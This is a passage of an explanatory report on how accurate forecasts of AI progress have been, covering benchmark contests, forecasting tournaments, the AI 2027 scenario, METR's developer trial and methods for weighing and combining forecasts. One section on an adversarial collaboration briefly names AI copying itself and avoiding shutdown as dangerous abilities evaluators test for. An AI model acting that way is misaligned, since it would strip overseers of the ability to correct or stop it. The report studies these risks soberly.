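| Explosion | Each improvement speeds up the next, remaining obstacles give way quickly, and people drop out of the process |
| Fizzle | AI takes over more and more of the work, but further improvements become too hard to find |
| Fixed bottleneck | AI does the coding and runs the experiments, but overall progress waits for steps that AI can't do |
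| Expanding work | People keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so they remain essential even if progress is fast |

All four are consistent with what the companies have reported so far, such as the rapid rise in the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads. Someone who expects an explosion can say that automating these tasks will help to automate the rest. Someone who expects a bottleneck can answer that Claude took over these tasks first because they were unusually easy to describe and check, so the increase only brings the bottleneck closer.

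Failures are just as ambiguous. At the time of the workshop, AI systems had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Some people might see that as a sign of limited intelligence, while others might blame poor software tools and expect sudden improvement once someone fixed them. Toner and colleagues conclude that each side can explain away evidence against its view, and that new data may not settle the argument in advance.

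Participants also disagreed about whether a system able to do AI research would quickly become good at other work. This may explain part of the gap between Clark's 2028 and the surveys' 2040s, because a person can expect AI to automate AI research soon and still think that automating all other jobs will take decades.

Toner and colleagues list several kinds of useful evidence, including how companies divide their spending between staff and computing, and whether they stop hiring junior engineers while still looking for research scientists. If human researchers kept moving to new kinds of work as AI took over the old ones, that would support the fourth picture.

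Toner and colleagues also rank the tasks of AI research in four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and setting the direction of the research. Benchmarks existed for the lower two levels, but they knew of none for the upper two. Forecasters disagree most about the upper two, and Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little data about those levels until shortly before full automation.

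## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been once the answer was known?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AI will build its own successors. But since 2016 people have made numerical forecasts about many smaller questions, such as the best score on a mathematics test or the revenue of AI companies, and a good number of those forecasts can now be scored. Several well-known cases fit the popular view that forecasters expect too little of AI on tests and too much of it in the real world, but others show the opposite.

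### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that his research group had released. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. Between 60 and 70 people made forecasts through Hypermind, a forecasting company, for a share of $5,000 per benchmark.

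| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

For MATH and MMLU, the true scores fell outside the ranges that the forecasters thought 90% likely to contain them. The best system in 2021 had solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected the record to pass 50% in 2025, but Google's Minerva model passed 50% in 2022.

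Minerva's score came out on the day the forecast resolved. If it had come out a day later, the official answer for 2022 would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters were still badly wrong about how fast AI was improving at mathematics, but the size of the error in the table depends a lot on the lucky timing of Minerva's release.

The average participant stood to earn about $20 per question, so perhaps they didn't try very hard. However, Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, about $2,500 to predict the record score on MATH in 2026. They gave it only about a one in four chance of being above 50%.

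Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022 for June 2023. By that June, the highest scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranked himself against four groups.

| Forecasters | Result |
|---|---|
| Metaculus users | Close on both tests, and slightly better than Steinhardt |
| Steinhardt | Close on both tests |
| AI experts in another tournament | Similar central forecasts, but probably too sure of them |
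| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Probably too low |
| Hypermind users | Good on MATH, far too low on MMLU |

The ranking of the two tournament groups was provisional because they had predicted scores for 2024, not 2023. Steinhardt compared their predictions with 2024 forecasts from Metaculus users, who had an extra year of information.

Hypermind's error on MMLU was avoidable. Its median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, and Steinhardt pointed out at the time that someone could probably reach about 74% just by combining two existing methods. He made his own forecast by listing ways AI might improve and guessing how much each would add. Most of those improvements happened, but he forgot that newer models would have more training data as well as being larger.

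A year earlier, Steinhardt had thought that AI experts were even worse than Hypermind's forecasters at predicting AI progress. He had based that on hallway conversations, and now suspects that experts do better when they have to write down a number and can win a little money. The experts who volunteer for a tournament may also be the ones who are good at forecasting.

Some insiders could have made much more accurate forecasts. A participant in both contests said he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

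### The Persuasion Tournament

The other tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and tried to change each other's minds. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

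| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score that AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score that AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score that AI reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad is a competition for the world's best high-school mathematicians. If superforecasters are well calibrated, about one in 43 events they give a 2.3% chance should happen, so one such surprise could be bad luck. But they also thought the other three outcomes were unlikely, and all three happened. Better language models produced all four results, so the results are not independent, but the superforecasters clearly expected too little from those models.

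The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Yet across all 38 questions, experts answering questions in their own field were no more accurate than superforecasters. This is partly because climate experts overestimated progress in climate technology by more than superforecasters did. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Climate experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

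Experts in AI and climate were more optimistic about their own technology than outsiders were, and this made their forecasts more accurate than outsiders' on AI but less accurate on climate. So the AI results alone don't show that the experts understood their field better, since they may just have been enthusiasts whose technology happened to do well.

Two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend, were more accurate than the typical individual forecaster in the tournament. This was partly because many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The median of the forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast, but there was no evidence that it was better than extending the trend.

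The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Survey milestones and the monthly panel

In a 2016 survey, AI Impacts and its partners asked researchers when AI would reach specific milestones. Several of the dates the researchers predicted have passed.

| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened |
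|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | About 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019, though not in that tournament |
| Beat the best players at the video game StarCraft II | About 2022 | AlphaStar beat two professionals by January 2019, though they were not the world's best |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | No robot could do it by then |
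| Write simple, readable programs in Python | About 2024 | Language models could do this by 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | About 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 |

AI reached the milestones involving language and code two or three years earlier than forecast. It reached the game milestones early or roughly on time, depending on how strictly one reads the question. The laundry forecast was too optimistic, even though folding a shirt looks easier than beating a professional at StarCraft. Researchers made the same kind of error in the 1950s, when they assumed that tasks people find easy would be easy for machines.

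LEAP, the monthly panel, has fewer resolved questions. The clearest case so far is METR's 80% time horizon, which by May 2026 had already passed the end-of-year forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported the panel's low median forecasts for a set of hard programming problems and reminded readers that its forecasters had underestimated AI before.

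In 2025 Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, said AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years. The economist Tyler Cowen said one to two years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gave early evidence for Cowen's estimate, at least on the institute's own test.

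A second comparison is nearly as close. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest in which a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within what chance could produce. A year earlier the professionals had won by about 20 points. Individual people still took the top four places. If the question is whether AI matches the very best human, it hasn't resolved yet, but Silver's estimate already looks much too long.

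### Predictions for 2025

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited its readers to forecast progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median of the 421 replies with the actual results.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
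| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

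These forecasters did far better on benchmarks than Hypermind's forecasters had three years earlier. Their RE-Bench forecast is particularly relevant to AI research, because a score of 1 means matching a solution by human experts. People who answered late had a much better starting point, because soon after the survey opened OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

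Respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue growth. The survey's revenue figure was several months out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high, and it did. Forecasters had doubted that a chatbot could give a beginner much useful help with such weapons. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would, and the survey's organisers judged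 that both had risen.

This group of experts was unusual because most had worked in AI for five years or less and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Even so, they overestimated AI's performance on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third, made different errors from the group. She reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She also underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion, little more than half the true figure. She noted that this combination of errors is the reverse of what the conventional wisdom about tests and real-world usefulness would suggest.

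### AI 2027 and earlier long-range predictions

The AI 2027 scenario gives specific numbers for each year, so it is easier to check than most stories about the future. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Its overall timing was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing.

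In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
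| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The figure of 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about compute, which mostly grew as expected. The team did not want compute to dominate the result, so it averaged by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Although the team graded its own forecast, it chose a method that made the forecast look worse, which is some reason to trust the grading.

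How accurate the forecast for METR's 80% time horizon looks depends on which projection is used. The time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as one of the model's central paths, but only 0.66 times as fast as the flawed line on the chart the team originally shared.

The team also calculated when the scenario's later events would happen if progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication in April 2025. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which moves those events to between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the team got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

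Some of the scenario's milestones for 2026 can already be checked. At the scenario's pace, an AI system would have had an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about one working week, and its 80% horizon must be shorter. AI has improved very quickly but is still behind the scenario on this measure.

People paid attention to AI 2027 partly because of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI that Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He correctly expected companies to spend over $100 million on training runs, models to do better when they reason in steps, and the United States to restrict exports of AI chips to China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of his errors. He expected the chip restrictions in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025,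 but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that never really came.

Kokotajlo therefore expected one AI ability to arrive later than it did and overestimated one of AI's effects on society, which fits the popular summary. His record is impressive, but it can't be scored. He attached no probabilities to most of the story, readers can choose which sentences count as predictions, and the judge in this case was a co-author of AI 2027.

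Ray Kurzweil's record shows how the result can depend on who judges the predictions and how far ahead the forecast is. Nine volunteers rated 42% of the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book true or weakly true. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong organised a second check, of 105 predictions for 2019 from the same book. Its 34 volunteers rated about a quarter true or weakly true and about half plainly false, so Kurzweil did noticeably worse at twenty years than at ten. Many of the failed predictions were about technology becoming part of everyday life, such as routine conversations with simulated people.

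### The slowdown that nobody expected

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial to measure how much AI tools speed up programmers. It recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, and the Claude models of the time.

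Before the results were known, METR asked the developers, economists and AI researchers how much AI would change the time needed.

| Who made the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists | 39% less |
| AI researchers | 38% less |
| The developers, before the trial | 24% less |
| The developers, after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The measured slowdown had a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but all three groups were wrong about the direction. Even after finishing the work, the developers believed that AI had helped them, so later productivity estimates based on self-reports, including those from Anthropic's staff, deserve some suspicion.

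METR's result applies to skilled people working on familiar code with early-2025 tools, and METR did not claim that AI slows down most programmers. A newcomer to a project might gain much more from an assistant that can explain the code.

METR began a larger trial later that year and reported early results in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

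The forecasters in the first trial may have been early rather than simply wrong, because the 24% saving the developers predicted is well within the interval estimated for the same people about a year later.

### Cars, code and company executives

Self-driving cars are the most familiar example of AI arriving later than predicted. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls, but Tesla did not do it. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020, and there were none. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car with no steering wheel in a commercial ride service by 2021, but in 2022 it stopped investing in the company developing the technology.

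Waymo, which began as a Google project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, and by 2025 it was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week in several cities. The cars arrived years later and in smaller numbers than their makers had promised. For most of that time they were not reliable enough to drive without a person ready to take over, so regulation and slow customers were not the only causes.

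In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Neither happened across the industry. Even at Anthropic, AI was writing only a little over 80% of the code fourteen months after his prediction. He was too early, but dismissing the idea as hype would have been further from the truth.

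Amodei also said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, a forecast that runs until 2030. Like Hinton's advice about radiologists, it depends on what employers do as well as what AI can do.

Other bold predictions did not come true. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated statements with verdicts, rates Musk's claim that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025 as mostly false. It also includes a forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of that year, but none did.

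### Forecasts for 2026

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers and AI, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had expected far too little progress, that AI experts had also expected too little, though by a smaller margin, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, readers should expect it in six to 18 months.

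Amodei's claim about code roughly fits that rule at the companies that use AI most, but not elsewhere. Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis doesn't fit it, though it falls outside the period Todd studied. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some interest in showing that people underestimated AI progress. But he also tested his own forecasts for the end of 2026 and found that they were too low.

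Cotra's forecasts for 2026 cover the period to 31 December. In January she expected the longest 50% time horizon to be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. METR's November figure, about a working week, is near the 40-hour mark. She also predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December, after guessing far too low the year before.

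She gave a 10% chance to an event much closer to full automation of AI research, in which the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. No company has claimed anything like this. If it does not happen, her Brier score on that question will be 0.01, which is excellent but weak evidence of forecasting skill, since anyone who gave the event a low probability will also score well.

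In March 2025, Anthropic told the American government that it expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, a deadline that has not yet passed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this as a more precise claim and gave that claim about a 6% chance. The post praises Anthropic for making a prediction, but says it would have been better to predict some intermediate steps too, so that people could check the company's reasoning earlier.

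### Are test scores underestimated and real effects overestimated?

One way to test the popular summary is to count only forecasts that a group made on a fixed list of questions, so that nobody could choose the surprising ones afterwards. Steinhardt's first round, the Persuasion Tournament, the 2025 survey and LEAP's time-horizon question together include 14 such forecasts of what AI would be able to do. Nine were too low, three were within about three points of the result, and two were too high.

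That supports the first half of the summary, but less strongly than it would appear from the nine-to-two count, because MATH and MMLU each appear twice and a few unexpectedly good language models caused most of the errors from 2021 and 2022. In the 2025 survey alone, two forecasts were too low, two were almost exactly right and one was too high. The forecasters had also changed. The 2025 respondents followed AI closely and expected a lot from it, whereas the forecasts from LEAP's broader panel were too low again in 2026.

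The choice of tests also affects the errors, because researchers tend to ask about new benchmarks on which AI still does badly. A score that starts at 7% can rise much further than it can fall, so the largest errors will be underestimates. But this can't explain why there are more underestimates than overestimates, because a well-calibrated median should be too low only about half the time. Some of the scores may also exaggerate what AI can do. Sarma and colleagues report that AI systems have often seen benchmark questions in their training data, and that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years.

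There is much less evidence for the second half. Only three of the group forecasts here are about effects outside the laboratory. Forecasters overestimated public concern about technology and how much AI would speed up METR's developers, but they underestimated revenue by almost half. The other examples, such as those about robotaxis and radiologists, are predictions by prominent individuals that people remember because they failed. Nobody has collected the cautious business forecasts that turned out to be right, or the ones that were too low.

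Revenue may have grown faster than expected because customers can buy an imperfect tool and use it only where it helps, whereas a driverless car has to work nearly every time. This distinction fits the cases better than the distinction between tests and the real world, but there are too few cases to be confident.

AI 2027 predicted both how good AI would become at coding tasks and how much it would speed up research at AI companies. Coding ability was roughly on schedule in early 2026, measured against the corrected path, but the research speedup was far behind. The AI Futures Project explained that it had published the scenario before METR's trial and had overestimated how useful AI already was. By the end of 2025, the team thought AI was helping about as much as it had originally believed AI was helping at the start of that year.

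In the scenario, AI makes research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In October METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The two numbers measure different things, since extra compute and staff could also have contributed to Anthropic's progress, and METR's estimate is uncertain. But the estimate suggests that the prediction that looked worst in early 2026 may prove to be less than a year too early.

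## Whose forecasts deserve more weight, and how can they be combined?

Jack Clark thinks AI will more likely than not be able to build its own successors by the end of 2028. Other well-informed people think this will take ideas nobody has had yet. Most readers can't settle the question by checking the technical arguments, so they have to decide how far to trust the people who make them. Psychologists have spent decades studying when expert judgement is reliable, mostly in fields far from AI.

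### When expert judgement is reliable

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. Over about twenty years he compared the probabilities they gave with what happened. The experts did no better at long-range political forecasting than untrained people who read newspapers, according to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Their accuracy was close to chance for events about five years away, and the experts who appeared most often in the media did worse than the obscure ones.

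In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock and several colleagues examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that covered periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where specialists had no advantage at short range. This suggests a rough test for AI forecasts. If specialists can't beat outsiders on questions about the next year, there is little reason to prefer their opinions about the next decade. In the Persuasion Tournament, AI experts gave the actual outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters did, which is mild evidence in their favour.

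The superforecasters come from a contest that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team that recruited thousands of volunteers and asked them how likely various world events were, such as a leader losing office by a certain date. Each year the team picked the best 2%. Most of these people were still among the best a year later, which would be unlikely if they had only been lucky. Forecasting is therefore partly a skill separate from knowledge of the subject. But most of the questions resolved within about a year, so the contest gives little evidence about forecasts for 2035.

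Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen next, and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They had expected to disagree about expertise, since Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement and Klein had studied people with excellent judgement, such as fire commanders, but they mostly agreed. Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions, and some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test was positive. Stock pickers don't, because any public sign that a share will rise has already raised its price.

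Experts also forecast some things in their field better than others. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain well but are worse at hail. Similarly, an AI researcher who can tell which experiments will work may be worse at telling when AI will run the whole laboratory, even if she assumes she can do both. Her confidence wouldn't show whether she was right. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure how each would do. He learned from the training school's figures that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

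### Next year's scores and full automation

Predictions about AI meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Question | Past pattern | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on a coding test a year from now | Several years of fairly steady growth | Within months |
| How much AI speeds up a company's research | Short, and researchers dispute it | Slow, and the company holds most of the data |
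| When AI will do all AI research | None | None until it happens |

Forecasters can learn to predict AI models' test scores. New models come out every few weeks, and the people who forecast 2025's benchmark results did far better than those who tried in 2021. They can't count on the pattern to continue, but they will find out quickly if it breaks.

Full automation of AI research meets neither condition. Forecasters who build a model, as the AI Futures Project did, don't have to guess the date directly, but they still rely on intuition for inputs such as how long a time horizon an automated coder would need. Nobody has had any practice at judging that.

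For short-range questions, a simple formula is often a better starting point than an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared professional judgement with mechanical rules, mostly in medicine and psychology. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. The rules did better largely because they were consistent, while people often judge the same case differently on different days. Similarly, in the Persuasion Tournament, extending the current trend gave more accurate forecasts than the typical forecaster did. But a formula needs many similar past cases and conditions that stay roughly the same. Full automation has no past cases, and it might change the conditions.

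### Access, money and reputation

Researchers at the leading AI companies use new models before the public does, which helps them most in forecasting the near future. If a company's best internal model is six months ahead of anything on the market, its staff have a large advantage in forecasting next spring but only a small one in forecasting 2035.

Many of these researchers also own shares in their employers, and a forecast that AI will soon build itself makes both the shares and their own work look more valuable. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and must manage investors' expectations to get it. But predicting early dates can also hurt a company financially, because alarming forecasts invite regulation, and a company that admits its research is speeding up may have to take expensive precautions under its own safety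 policy.

It is harder to correct a forecast for the influence of colleagues than for the influence of money. A researcher who hears every day that automation is close may come to believe it without noticing why. She may also be right, since her colleagues have seen the same models. Field et al. found that company researchers saw a clearer path to automation than academics did, but could not tell how much of the difference came from better information.

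Academics and independent critics have reputations at stake too. Someone who has argued for twenty years that neural networks lack something essential would have to admit a large mistake to change their mind. Yann LeCun has founded a company to build the kind of AI that he thinks should replace language models, so he also gains if investors believe him. The critics' main handicap is that they can usually test only models that companies have already released, sometimes with restrictions on AI research. But they don't need a company's permission to publish results that embarrass it, and they usually describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.

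Superforecasters have long track records scored by others, which most people in the other groups lack. They often start from how frequently similar events have happened and adjust from there. This works well for elections and coups, but less well for events with no precedent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, superforecasters and experts in the Persuasion Tournament gave similar answers on questions with clear past data, such as global warming, but disagreed about things that had never happened, such as AI catastrophes. The superforecasters also underestimated AI on the questions that have resolved. Some of them knew the field well, though. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought he knew as much about its risks as any expert he dealt with.

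Sarma and colleagues conclude that there is no empirical basis for weighting knowledge of AI against skill at forecasting in forecasts of AGI. For nearer questions there is some basis. Forecasts of next year's test scores should start from the trend and draw on specialists' views about whether to adjust it. The people with the best measurements deserve the most weight on how much AI speeds up research, and at the moment those are probably METR and the companies' own data teams. No group has earned much more trust than the others on the date of full automation.

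### Eight weeks of argument

If the groups disagreed only because one knew more, a long discussion should persuade the other. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*). The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters.

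The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and holding video calls about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

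| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The discussion contributed little even to this small movement. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so they hadn't misunderstood each other.

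The best crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A small change is unsurprising, because a consistent forecaster can't expect the answer to any question to move her in a particular direction. If she expected the evidence to bring her estimate down to 10%, she should already be at 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a participant who puts catastrophe at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. She would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't, and the weighted average of the two is 25%.

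The two groups mostly agreed about the technology. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to general outlook. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the worried group reasoned from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

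The experiment was small, and the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so ordinary experts might converge more. It was also about catastrophe, and people may agree more easily on when AI will automate research. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects reported that someone had changed their mind, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

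Tetlock, who also worked on the AI project, and his colleagues propose that rival schools of thought agree in advance on what each expects to happen and stake their reputations on it. Clark and his critics could do this now, for example by each stating the chance that, in a repeat of Kirgis and colleagues' test by the end of 2027, the original authors will accept an AI agent's paper. The result would not settle the argument about 2028, but it would come sooner and be harder to explain away.

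### Combining the forecasts

A reader who can't choose between forecasters can combine their forecasts. Suppose three people give 60%, 20% and 5% as the chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The mean of their forecasts is about 28%.

Another common method averages the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 60% becomes 1.5, 20% becomes 0.25 and 5% becomes about 0.053. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product:

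(1.5 × 0.25 × 0.053)^(1/3) ≈ 0.27

Odds of 0.27 correspond to a chance of 0.27/1.27, or 21%. This is lower than the ordinary average of 28% because the method works with ratios, so a forecast close to zero counts for more. If the sceptic says 0.1% instead of 5%, the ordinary average falls only to 27%, but the chance calculated from the geometric mean of the odds falls from 21% to about 7%. If he says 0%, that chance falls to zero, whatever the other two think.

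The ordinary average makes sense for someone who believes one of the three forecasters is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are estimating honestly from partial and noisy evidence, and if the sceptic has good reasons for choosing 0.1% instead of 5%. Few people can tell those two probabilities apart when they think about AI in 2028, which favours the ordinary average or the median (20% here). The choice of method changes the answer by eight points, much less than the 55 points between the forecasters.

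How much the forecasters' evidence overlaps can matter far more. Suppose three other invented forecasters all began at 20%, or odds of 0.25. Each then saw evidence that multiplied the odds by six, to 1.5, so each now says 60%. If they saw three unrelated pieces of evidence, someone who knew all three should multiply the starting odds by six three times, which gives odds of 54, or a 98% chance. If they all looked at the same METR chart, there is only one piece of evidence, and the right answer is still 60%.

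In the intelligence contest, Tetlock and Mellers' team averaged the volunteers' forecasts and then moved the average further from 50%, because each volunteer had only some of the available information. This adjustment improved accuracy, but it would be a mistake for forecasters who all rely on one trend.

A formula from statistics shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a crowd. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, then *n* forecasters are worth

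*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten people are worth about 1.8 independent forecasters, and even a thousand would be worth less than two. Nobody has measured the correlation among people who forecast AI research. It is probably high, because Clark, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Chan and colleagues all use METR's time horizons. If METR's tasks are a poor guide to real research, all of them will be wrong in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks, which can also produce shared errors.

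A single combined number also hides how little the forecasters know. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and nobody can say where in that range without seeing the other sides. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly of this kind, and that methods that keep the lower and upper figures separate can be as rigorous as a single probability. For the three invented forecasters, a range of 5% to 60% would be less misleading than 28%, though less convenient.

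### Checking Clark's 60%

Clark's forecast is a good one to examine because he gives his reasons.

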